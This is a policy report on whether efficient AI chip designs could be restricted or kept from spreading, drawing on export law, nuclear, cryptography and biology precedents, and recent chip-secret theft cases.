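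In October 2023 several members of Congress called for restrictions on RISC-V. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that China was using it to get around American dominance of chip intellectual property. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on competition with China, wanted Americans to need an export licence before doing any work on RISC-V with Chinese organisations. Eighteen lawmakers wrote to the Commerce Department about it the next month. Calista Redmond, then the head of RISC-V International, replied that the standard was no different from other open standards such as Ethernet, and that restrictions would cut companies off from the best suppliers and slow the development of better chips. Her organisation had moved its legal home from the US to Switzerland in 2020 because members worried about political disruption.

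The Commerce Department said in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks of RISC-V but had to avoid harming American companies in international standards groups. Three months later, BIS adopted the current wording of its standards exemption, which covers technology released to develop a standard that will be published. With a few exceptions, such as cryptography, the technology must be subject to only the lightest controls. An American engineer can therefore discuss a new RISC-V instruction with Chinese colleagues, but the exemption wouldn't cover giving them the controlled design of a fast processor that uses it. BIS lists no restriction on RISC-V in its November 2026 summary.

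RISC-V matters less for AI chip efficiency than the argument in Congress might suggest, because an instruction set doesn't specify how to build a fast or efficient processor. Two chips that run the same instructions can differ greatly in speed and efficiency. Meta uses RISC-V cores in its own AI chips, but much of the performance comes from the matrix units and memory around them. The dispute does show how little a government can do about published knowledge. Gallagher's proposal would have left the existing specification public and restricted only future collaboration, which China could have continued with everyone else.

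### Taiwan, the Netherlands and China

Taiwan relies more on espionage and trade-secret law. It amended its National Security Act in 2022 to punish people who take trade secrets in "national core key technologies" for use abroad, with prison terms of up to twelve years for the most serious cases. The list includes chip manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below, and advanced packaging. In August 2025, prosecutors used the law to indict three former TSMC employees over secrets from its two-nanometre process. The recipient's nationality matters less than in American law, but the information must be a secret that someone improperly obtained or disclosed. If TSMC published it, the offence would no longer apply. The list also covers manufacturing more clearly than the architecture of AI chips.

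The Netherlands applies EU export rules, which cover electronic transfers of software and technology out of the EU and exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. The Dutch government has added national controls on chipmaking machines because ASML, which makes them, is based there. Unlike the US, the EU has no general deemed-export rule, so a Dutch company can usually explain a controlled design to a Chinese employee in Eindhoven without an export licence, unless the technology came from the US and American rules apply. In 2025 the Dutch government published a draft law to screen researchers who want access to sensitive knowledge, which would close part of this gap at universities and research institutes.

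China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data and, like the American rules, can apply when a Chinese citizen or organisation supplies a controlled item to a foreigner, even if the item never leaves China. Chinese officials have concentrated on materials and processing methods where China leads, such as gallium and rare earths, rather than on AI chip designs. They could add chip designs if Chinese companies took the lead in that field. Such a control would presumably serve the same purpose as the American one, keeping an advantage over the other side, and would not stop Chinese companies from building the chips.

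### What the current rules do not reach

The largest gap in these controls is inside the United States. If a group of American citizens and green-card holders designed a chip a hundred times as efficient as the H100, no general rule would require them to stop, to keep the design secret from other Americans or to tell the government. The foundry rule requires quarterly reports on authorised designers, but these cover only product names, categories and quantities, and they aren't required for approved companies such as Nvidia. Officials might first learn of the chip's efficiency when the product launched. Even requiring confidential notice, the mildest of the measures described earlier, would therefore take a new rule.

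US controls also mostly don't reach foreign designers who work without American technology. A Swiss or Chinese team can develop an architecture from published papers and its own ideas, then share it with anyone its own country's law allows. The US gains influence when the team uses American design tools or wants a foundry with American equipment to make the chip. It would lose much of that influence if the chip performed well even when made on older equipment that the team could buy elsewhere.

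The AI-chip controls use the wrong measure, so they miss some designs. The AI entry would not cover the 7-watt chip described above, although ten such chips would match an H100. Other entries might still cover the chip's technology, but BIS wrote those with conventional processors in mind. The foundry rule's presumption would also not apply to an analogue or photonic chip made on an old process, so a foundry would have little reason to check it.

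The rules are least clear about AI systems that design chips. In January 2025, BIS created a control on the parameters of advanced AI models. Morrison Foerster note that it came from the same unenforced package as a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. BIS removed the control in the November 2026 rule, so exporting a model that is good at circuit design no longer needs a licence under that entry. If a foreign user asks such a model on an American server for a better matrix unit, the reply might count as an export of controlled technology. But the provider may not know that the circuit is new, or good enough to be controlled, until somebody tests it.

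## What happened when governments restricted other dual-use research?

Officials have tried to restrict dual-use research, meaning research with legitimate uses whose results could also cause serious harm, in nuclear technology, cryptography, biology and microelectronics. Congress made nearly all nuclear information secret in 1946, so an American company that found a better way to enrich uranium could not freely explain it to other Americans, as it could with even the most efficient AI chip design. In the other three fields, officials had weaker powers and less success. Secrecy mostly delayed the spread of research rather than preventing it, and the delay was longest where outsiders also needed factories or rare materials.

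### Nuclear research and the "born secret" rule

Physicists themselves set the first limits on publishing nuclear fission research. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how the physicist Leo Szilard began asking colleagues in America, Britain and France in February 1939 to hold back their fission papers. He failed that year, partly because he couldn't reach an agreement with the French group. By June 1940 another physicist, Gregory Breit, was running a committee that read American fission papers before publication. It sent sensitive papers to a few researchers and promised to publish them later with their original dates, so that nobody would lose credit. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommends a similar arrangement, in which AI labs would store findings in private, time-stamped repositories.

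One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Quist thinks the German programme might have gone quite differently if the American result had been published. This may be the best example of scientists' self-censorship working, but it depended on a German mistake and on a small group of experts who feared the same enemy. The silence also gave away information, because in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing fission papers and wrote to Stalin about it.

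After the war, Congress had to decide how much of this secrecy to keep. The first draft of the Atomic Energy Act would have left basic science open and restricted only related technical information. Legislators found it too hard to draw a line between the two, so the Act of 1946 covered almost everything: the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and its use to generate power. People call such information "born secret" because it is secret from the moment anyone creates it, without an official having to classify it. The rule applies even to someone who has never worked for the government. Quist points out that a person without a security clearance could create restricted information and then not be allowed to possess it.

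The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 did not keep the atomic bomb an American monopoly for long. Spies inside the wartime project, such as Klaus Fuchs, had already passed designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a bomb in 1949. Secrecy also hindered civilian nuclear power, so Congress loosened the rules in 1954, and from 1955 companies could apply for permits to see restricted information for civilian purposes. A rule that let only approved firms see efficient chip designs could work much like these permits.

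### The Progressive case

The hardest test of the born-secret rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had worked out the main principles of the hydrogen bomb, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article. The government sued, and court orders kept the magazine from publishing for six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

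In his ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building one also takes a large, sophisticated industry. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". He reasoned that the knowledge could not be as easy to come by as the magazine claimed, because only five countries had the weapon 26 years after the first American one. Even if others would get there eventually, he thought time could sometimes matter a great deal. He also considered wrongly banning the article a less serious mistake than wrongly allowing it, because a court could later lift the ban but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

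Much of this also applies to chips. A paper on a hyper-efficient design would save other teams a long search, even though it wouldn't give them a fab. But Warren relied on a statute written for nuclear information, and he found that publication threatened "grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm". Congress hasn't passed a similar statute for chips, and the government would struggle to argue that the harm from a chip paper is direct or immediate.

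The ban failed because in September 1979 a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher with essentially the same information. The government dropped the case, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on 1 October (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). No higher court ever ruled on whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge when they cite it as a precedent for their treaty. The magazine published the article that November. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with its help, which suggests that industrial capacity was a bigger obstacle than knowledge of the design.

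### How enrichment technology spread

Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel to AI chips than bomb design is. It produces the scarce material that a weapon needs, and better technology has made enrichment plants much smaller and harder to detect. Most natural uranium is useless for a bomb, so a country has to concentrate the rare isotope uranium-235. The early American plants mainly did this by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers. Centrifuges, which spin the gas at very high speed, do the same work with far less energy.

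*Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp on the difference between early uranium enrichment and later centrifuge plants. Early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year, fitted in a school cafeteria and ran on a single diesel generator. Kemp put the cost of such a plant in 2014 at as little as $20 million.

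A rough calculation gives similar results. Enrichment plants measure their output in separative work units (SWU), and uranium for a simple bomb takes about 5,000 of them. Diffusion uses around 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU and a modern centrifuge around 50:

Diffusion: 5,000 × 2,400 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 1,400 kW

Centrifuges: 5,000 × 50 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 29 kW

A country using centrifuges would therefore need only 29 kilowatts to enrich enough uranium for one bomb in a year, about the same as Parshall's figure for a cluster of sixteen H100s with cooling. The difference in power use between diffusion and centrifuges is larger in practice, because nobody can build a diffusion plant small enough to make just one bomb's worth a year.

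American officials saw the danger early. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had helped develop a simple centrifuge as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, and he rebuilt it at the University of Virginia in the late 1950s. In 1960 the US classified its centrifuge research and persuaded its European allies to do the same, but Zippe's unclassified report was already in circulation. Later in the decade, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four American companies to stop their private centrifuge research, and Quist says they complied. This is probably the closest precedent for the chip-design clause in Article VIII, because a government asked private firms to stop looking for a more efficient way to do something legal.

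That stopped the companies but not other countries. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany developed centrifuges together through a company called Urenco. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that a centrifuge's annual output rose from 1 separative work unit or less to nearly 100 by 2004. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for one of the project's Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

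Countries could also develop centrifuges without theft. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could now build basic machines without foreign help or controlled materials. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) adds that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and technical resources. Kemp therefore wants governments to put more effort into reducing countries' desire for nuclear weapons, since governments are less and less able to limit the capacity to make them.

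Secrecy may still have helped. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Iran received centrifuge drawings from Khan's network in 1987 but didn't enrich uranium at its Natanz plant until 2006, so even a country with stolen designs had years of work left. But inspections, sabotage, alliances and lack of interest also held countries back, and it's hard to say how much of the delay came from secrecy.

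Secrecy about centrifuges probably hurt the American enrichment industry. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reported that centrifuges did most of the world's enrichment and that only the US and France still had diffusion plants. The main commercial enrichment plant in the US today belongs to Urenco. The US government's decades-long monopoly on enrichment and its decision to cancel its own centrifuge plant in 1985 also contributed to the industry's decline.

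The US has since tried a milder approach. In June 2001 the Energy Secretary ruled that privately developed information about laser enrichment was restricted. Silex Systems, the Australian company behind the process, could keep developing it with American partners, but under secrecy rules. A government could treat a hyper-efficient chip the same way, letting the inventor continue while controlling who sees the details.

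### Cryptography

Until the 1970s, nearly all serious research on codes took place inside governments. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a method that let two strangers agree on a secret key over a line that others could monitor. Researchers at MIT followed with a practical encryption system, RSA. This work worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US. But Congress had never made cryptography classified from the moment of its creation, so officials had to rely on laws written for other purposes.

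The US government tried several ways to restrict cryptography research. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the main engineering society that its members might break arms-export law by presenting papers on cryptography. In 1978 the patent office put secrecy orders on two inventions, one of them by a university professor, and lifted both within months after a public outcry. Justice Department lawyers advised that year that requiring academics to get a licence before publishing would be unconstitutional. In 1981 the NSA and the universities settled on voluntary review, in which authors could send papers to the agency before publication and it could request changes but not require them. Most research was published as normal under this system.

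The government did better for a while with controls on products. The State Department treated encryption software as a weapon under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover military exports. By the early 1990s, companies could easily export most products only in weak versions with 40-bit secret keys. Such a key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, about a trillion, and each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In 1995 a French student found one of these keys in eight days with borrowed computers. If computers double in speed every eighteen months, a 40-bit key loses the equivalent of one bit of strength in that time. Because the limit didn't rise as computers got faster, customers abroad had more and more reason to buy from other suppliers.

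Software itself was easy to leak. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP reached the internet in 1991 and was soon in use around the world. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules on software didn't cover books. European volunteers scanned a later edition to recreate the program.

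Academics also challenged the encryption controls in court. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to teach a class about computers and the law without getting a licence to discuss encryption with foreign students. In *Junger v. Christopher*, he asked a federal court to stop the government from requiring a licence before he or his students disclosed information to anyone. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued over an encryption program he had written. In 1999 an appeals court agreed with Bernstein that source code can be protected speech and that the licensing system was unconstitutional, but it later withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court agreed with Junger that code can be protected speech, but did not decide whether the controls were lawful.

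The Supreme Court never settled the question, because the government loosened its export rules on encryption first. President Clinton moved most encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's ordinary export controls in late 1996, and in January 2000 the department allowed companies to export most commercial encryption products after a single review. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and foreign firms were ready to sell it.

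For some years these controls probably kept strong encryption out of mass-market software, which was what the NSA most wanted, but they never kept the knowledge from spreading. They also continued to weaken security after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick about a third of secure websites into using the old export-grade encryption, which software makers had never fully removed.

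### Biology

In biology, scientists and funding agencies have imposed most of the restrictions. When researchers learned to combine DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, some worried about accidentally creating a new disease. In July 1974, leading biologists called for a pause on certain experiments. At the Asilomar conference in California the following February, about 150 people, mostly scientists, agreed to let most of the work resume under safety precautions and to put off the riskiest experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

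The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into guidelines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not occur. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to clone the gene for human insulin took its experiment to a high-security British military laboratory because the American rules demanded extreme precautions for human DNA. Apart from such delays, the guidelines did little harm to research. They remained in place long after the early fears had faded, and NIH did not propose a full replacement until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026).

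Asilomar worked under unusually good conditions. The field was small, the participants mostly knew each other, and industry had barely started. The participants restricted experiments rather than knowledge, and expected the limits to be temporary. AI chip design, by contrast, has thousands of engineers, a huge industry and fierce competition between countries.

The argument over bird flu was harder because the results already existed. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each made versions of the H5N1 virus that could pass between ferrets through the air. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*. In December a panel that advises the US government on biosecurity asked both journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. Scientists who needed those details for vaccines or surveillance would have received them separately.

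Nobody could find a workable way to share the papers with only some researchers. Officials would have had to decide who around the world deserved access and then keep the papers from spreading further. Fouchier had also already described his results at a conference. In March 2012, after seeing revised manuscripts and new information, the panel voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and twelve to six to recommend the same for Fouchier's. Both came out within months. The Dutch government had also required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his final paper to *Science*, which he did under protest, although EU rules exempt basic scientific research.

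The lasting effect was on what governments would fund. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work for about a year, and from 2014 to 2017 the US suspended new funding for some experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The US government issued oversight policies in 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024. Universities had prepared for the 2024 policy to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, but an executive order superseded it the day before.

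The United States Government (2026) replaced all four in July with a *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". This means experiments that could significantly harm society and that seek or seriously risk one of seven outcomes, such as making a microbe spread more easily. An independent board reviews proposals that might qualify. Researchers or institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy doesn't ban privately funded experiments (that would take a new law), and it mostly leaves journals to review papers before publication.

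The policy also treats designing a biological agent differently from making one. Purely computational research remains legal and eligible for funding, even if it produces designs for new biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The restrictions begin when someone plans to create or modify the organism. Applied to chips, this approach would restrict fabs but not designers.

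Dangerous research has proved difficult to define. Earlier policies relied partly on lists of particular microbes. The new US policy covers any biological agent and asks researchers to predict the risk, including whether an outcome has a "non-trivial likelihood". Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks this one could be both too loose and too strict, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. About half of the 40 projects that the government suspended in 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad categories will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*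 (2026) keeps suspended projects on hold until the agency issues detailed requirements, which were due in mid-November.

### Microchips and university science

The US has already argued over whether to restrict university research on chips. By 1980 American officials believed that the Soviet Union was building weapons with Western electronics, and the Defense Department had started a programme to develop very fast chips for the military. Some officials wanted export rules to apply to university research and teaching in the field. In early 1980 the government had the organisers of a conference on a new type of computer memory withdraw invitations to scientists from communist countries. In 1981 the presidents of five leading universities, including Stanford and MIT, protested that such rules would force them to keep foreign students out of classes and laboratories. In 1982 the Defense Department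 had authors withdraw more than a hundred papers from an optics conference in San Diego shortly before it began.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, set up a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Its 1982 report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, found that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but very little of it through universities or open publication. Most came through spying, illegal sales and legal trade in equipment. The panel preferred staying ahead through faster research, or "security by accomplishment", to relying on secrecy.

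It still allowed for a few grey areas and had microelectronics partly in mind. It recommended limits on unclassified university research only if the work met all four of its conditions. Hyper-efficient AI chips would meet some of them:

| The Corson panel's condition | Would research on hyper-efficient AI chips meet it? |
|---|---|
| The technology moves quickly from basic science to application | Probably, though manufacture adds a year or more |
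| It has direct military uses, or it has civilian and military uses and concerns production methods | Production methods would qualify; a general architectural idea might not |
| It would give the adversary a significant military benefit soon | Perhaps, if the adversary could make the chip |
| The US is the only source, or other sources guard it equally well | Mostly not, since researchers in many countries publish on chip architecture |

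Even for research that met all four criteria, the panel proposed only barring some foreign nationals from taking part and giving the sponsoring agency 60 days to request changes to a paper. Under its proposal, the agency could block publication only by classifying the work.

President Reagan adopted much of this approach in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. The directive leaves the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and makes classification the way to control federally funded research that needs protection. The Bush administration reaffirmed it in 2001, and the export exemption described earlier still uses its definition of fundamental research. That definition excludes industrial design and production, so it covers a professor's paper on chip architecture but not Nvidia's circuit code. Because the directive is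 a presidential policy and not a law, a president could withdraw it.

The restrictions made things difficult for conferences and universities for a few years, but they never grew into a general system of control. Meanwhile, another part of the Defense Department took the opposite approach. From 1981 it funded MOSIS, a service that let students and professors send chip designs to commercial fabs. Research at Berkeley and Stanford on simpler instruction sets benefited from MOSIS and later influenced most of the world's processors.

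### How AI chip design compares

Whether a restriction on chip designs could work depends partly on which of these fields chip design most resembles.

| | Uranium enrichment | Cryptography | Pathogen research | AI chip design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a user needs besides the information | Uranium and precision workshops | An ordinary computer | A laboratory and biological materials | An advanced fab and usually HBM |
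| Who has the expertise | Small national programmes at first | A few academics in the 1970s, a large industry by the 1990s | Laboratories worldwide | Perhaps a few thousand leading experts and many more competent engineers |
| Civilian benefits | Reactor fuel, for few customers | Security for most online services | Vaccines, treatments and surveillance | Cheaper AI for nearly every industry |
| Route to harm | Short, once a state decides to build a bomb | Helps criminals and enemy states hide messages | Direct, through an accident or attack | Through manufacture, then an AI system, then its misuse or failure |
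| Can rules pick out a dangerous subset? | Fairly well | By key length, but the limit dated quickly | With difficulty | By measured efficiency, once a chip exists |

The biggest difference between chips and cryptography is that using a chip design requires a foundry, while anyone who read about RSA could write a program and use it the same day. Manufacturing also limits the spread of chips more than that of centrifuges, because a country can make basic centrifuges with 1960s technology but cannot make an H100 with it.

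The number of experts is less encouraging. Scher and colleagues guess that a few thousand hardware researchers are crucial, few enough that a government could track them. But Szilard had to persuade perhaps a few dozen physicists, who had all recently learned the same frightening fact. Chip engineers work for rival companies in several countries, and many don't think their work is dangerous.

Civilian demand did more than the courts to end the controls on encryption. Demand for efficient AI chips would be at least as strong, because they lower the electricity bill of every company that runs AI models. By contrast, only a few hundred reactors use enriched uranium, so governments can license the suppliers while inconveniencing few people.

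Chip designs would harm people only indirectly, which weakens the legal case for secrecy more than the moral one. A restriction can be worthwhile even if the harm takes several steps, as long as it is large enough and nobody can stop it more easily at a later step. But governments can still intervene after a chip design spreads, by watching fabs, tracking chips and inspecting data centres, whereas a dangerous virus may leave very little time between the experiment and an outbreak.

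A chip's efficiency is easier to define than a virus's danger. An inspector can measure FLOP per joule at a stated precision, while a microbiologist has to guess what a modified virus might do. This helps regulators more with finished chips than with research, because a team that tries a new way to move data may not know until late in the project whether it will save 5% or 90% of the energy. A rule on research would have to cover many harmless ideas to catch the important one. Scientists make much the same complaint about the new pathogen policy.

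The best argument that chip design is like uranium enrichment is that neither is dangerous on its own, but each makes a scarce input to something dangerous. Enrichment once needed enormous plants that outsiders could see and only rich states could afford. Centrifuges changed that, and the design had already spread by the time governments took the change seriously. Hyper-efficient chips could likewise make data centres cheaper and harder to detect. On this view, the US was right to stop private centrifuge research and should have acted sooner, because even a few years' delay would have been very valuable. Governments also have a better chance of controlling chips than they had with centrifuges, because the chip supply chain is so narrow, at least until somebody finds a good design that an ordinary fab can make.

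The comparison with cryptography is strongest for the information itself. RTL code is text, like encryption software, and just as easy to copy. American courts have treated encryption source code as speech, and they might well do the same for a professor's hardware code. Much of the basic knowledge is already public, firms have strong commercial reasons to improve on it, and foreign competitors would fill any gap left by an American ban. Scientists would keep finding exceptions, as PGP's supporters did when they published its source code in books. The US gave up restricting encryption even though one of its agencies initially had a near-monopoly on the expertise, and it has no such monopoly in chip architecture.

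On balance, published architectural ideas look much more like cryptography, and manufacturing knowledge looks more like enrichment. Circuit code and layouts fall in between, since they are easy to copy but useless without a suitable fab. This favours controlling production over banning research, because export rules limited the spread of encryption products for years while papers circulated freely. The main reason to doubt this conclusion is the centrifuge. If a new chip were as easy to make as a centrifuge, controls on fabs would fail too, and the years gained by keeping its design secret might be the only time governments had to prepare.

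## Could efficient chip designs be kept from spreading?

A new idea for an efficient AI chip would probably stay exclusive for a year or two at most, because competitors would steal it, hire someone who knew it, or think of it themselves. Making the chips in large numbers can take much longer. China's recent experience suggests that governments can extend that time by denying a rival access to chipmaking machines and memory, but this wouldn't work for a chip that an ordinary fab could make.

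### Theft by insiders

In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about Google's TPU AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. According to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), Ding copied more than two thousand pages to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. While still at Google, he founded a company in China and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

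A judge threw out part of Ding's conviction on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the judge upheld the trade-secret counts but acquitted Ding of espionage, because the theft had been "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and the evidence didn't prove that he had intentionally worked with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing the rest of the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. There is no public sign that the company ever built a chip. Still, it's not very reassuring that such a disorganized theft could continue at Google for about a year.

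The leak of TSMC's two-nanometre secrets needed even less technical skill. A former TSMC engineer had joined the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chip equipment maker, and wanted to help it win orders for TSMC's newest production lines. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) describes how, from August 2023, he got old colleagues to open internal documents on their work laptops while he photographed the screens with his phone. Another engineer, who had no access to the database, used an unsuspecting colleague's login and sent the former engineer more photographs until June 2025.

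The courts sentenced the former engineer to ten years in prison, the man with the borrowed login to six, and two others to three and two years. Taiwan's Supreme Court made the two longest sentences final on 30 July 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026). A Tokyo Electron employee received a suspended ten-month sentence for destroying evidence (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*). Also in July 2026, prosecutors charged four other former TSMC employees with stealing technology to take to China. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) describes this as the first case of its kind.

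Google and TSMC already had strong commercial reasons to guard these files. A law restricting chip designs could add longer prison sentences, but it's hard to see how it would stop someone from photographing a screen. Letting fewer people see the whole design would probably help more, though it would slow engineering.

### Engineers who change jobs

People can also carry knowledge to a new employer without taking any files. Liang Mong-song, a senior TSMC researcher, went to Samsung, and a Taiwanese court temporarily barred him from working there over TSMC's secrets. The ban had expired by the time he became co-head of SMIC, China's leading foundry, in 2017. Within about two years SMIC was producing 14-nanometre chips.

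The most ambitious recruitment has been for EUV lithography. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. Former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). Particle.news' *China Reportedly Builds EUV Chipmaking Prototype With Help From Former ASML Engineers* adds that Huawei coordinates the project, which employs more than a thousand engineers. The prototype, finished in early 2025, produced EUV light but had made no chips. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

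Recruiting the right people got China a prototype but not a production machine, and possibly saved it years. A chip architecture would be easier to transfer this way, since one engineer can explain the main idea in an afternoon.

### What a buyer can learn from the chip

Once a chip is sold, rivals can have specialists remove its layers one at a time and photograph them under an electron microscope. Epoch AI reports in a study of Huawei's plans to 2031 that analysts who took apart Huawei's leading AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, identified logic made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

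Identifying who made a chip is much easier than recovering a design that someone else could manufacture. An H100's billions of transistors lie under many layers of wiring. Even a perfect reconstruction would produce only a layout for TSMC's process, without the original code or the engineers' reasons for their choices.

Running test programs on a chip costs less and can still reveal a lot about its design. In 2018, engineers at the investment firm Citadel ran small programs on Nvidia's V100 to work out the sizes and speeds of its memories and how it encodes instructions. Such measurements would probably reveal a new way of moving data, at least in outline. A company could try to prevent this by keeping the chips in its own data centres and only renting them out, but customers could still run programs on them.

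### Finding the same idea independently

Chip designers all face the same few bottlenecks, so they often arrive at similar solutions. Google started using its first TPU, built around a large grid of multipliers, in 2015 and published the details in April 2017. The following month, Nvidia announced the V100, which had its own circuits for multiplying blocks of numbers, too soon to have copied Google's paper. Huawei announced AI chips with a similar matrix unit in 2018. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson had published the idea behind Google's grid in the late 1970s.

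Stacked logic, where a manufacturer bonds one layer of computing circuits on top of another, is a similar case. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship its first AI chips of this kind in 2028, and Huawei in 2030. The two companies chose the technique for different reasons. Huawei turned to it because it can't buy the machines to print smaller transistors, while Nvidia will stack transistors that are already smaller. Huawei would therefore have had a reason to stack circuits even if Nvidia had kept its plans secret.

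AI models may shorten the time between one team's discovery of a chip design and another team's independent discovery of it. The models that found the circuit improvements described earlier have commercial successors that anyone can pay to use, so a firm that withheld an AI-generated multiplier design might not stop others from generating it themselves. Architectural ideas may be harder to rediscover, because a model has many more options to search and needs long simulations to compare them. Nobody seems to have tested how often separate teams using the same model reach the same chip design, and a government considering controls could do so fairly cheaply.

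### What a copier still lacks

A rival with the full design still has to make the chip, and much of the skill required isn't written down. SMIC produced 7-nanometre chips three to four years after TSMC, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes its yields, the share of chips that work, as poor. Large chips suffer most. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the yield is

*Y* = *e*^(−*AD*)

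where *A* is the chip's area and *D* the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip that works 70% of the time. At the same defect density, an AI chip of 800 square millimetres would work only 12% of the time. By the same formula, a 665-square-millimetre piece would have a yield of 18% and a 400-square-millimetre piece 35%. Huawei shrank its logic pieces by about this much between the 910C and its current Ascend 950, and Epoch thinks yield was the likely reason.

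Equipment takes longer still. ASML spent nearly two decades perfecting its EUV machines, which weigh about 180 tons and cost about $250 million each, and it has never sold one to China, according to TechRepublic's *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’*. Anyone who had the drawings for such a machine would still need suppliers who can make its mirrors and lasers.

HBM is now the tightest constraint on Huawei. Epoch estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. About 750,000 of them will use ordinary, slower memory, 510,000 will use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, and only 240,000 will use Chinese HBM.

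Someone who copied a chip but not its software could lose most of the benefit. The same Nvidia GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Even a company that invents an efficient design has to wait before it can make the chips. Huawei is introducing stacked logic in its phones this year but doesn't plan to use it in an AI chip until 2030. Phone chips are small and run cool, so its engineers can learn the process on them. If they stacked two 800-square-millimetre pieces now, about one stack in a hundred would work, even before counting bonding failures.

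### Designs that need a leading fab, and designs that don't

Suppose someone stole the complete design of Rubin, Nvidia's latest generation of AI chips, and turned to SMIC because TSMC refused to make it. TSMC makes Rubin chips with about 224 million transistors per square millimetre. SMIC's best process in mass production reaches 113 million, so the same circuit would need about twice as much silicon. The engineers would have to lay out the chip again, divide it into more pieces, find high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for it and accept a higher electricity bill. The theft might save them some design work, but they still couldn't get anything close to the original.

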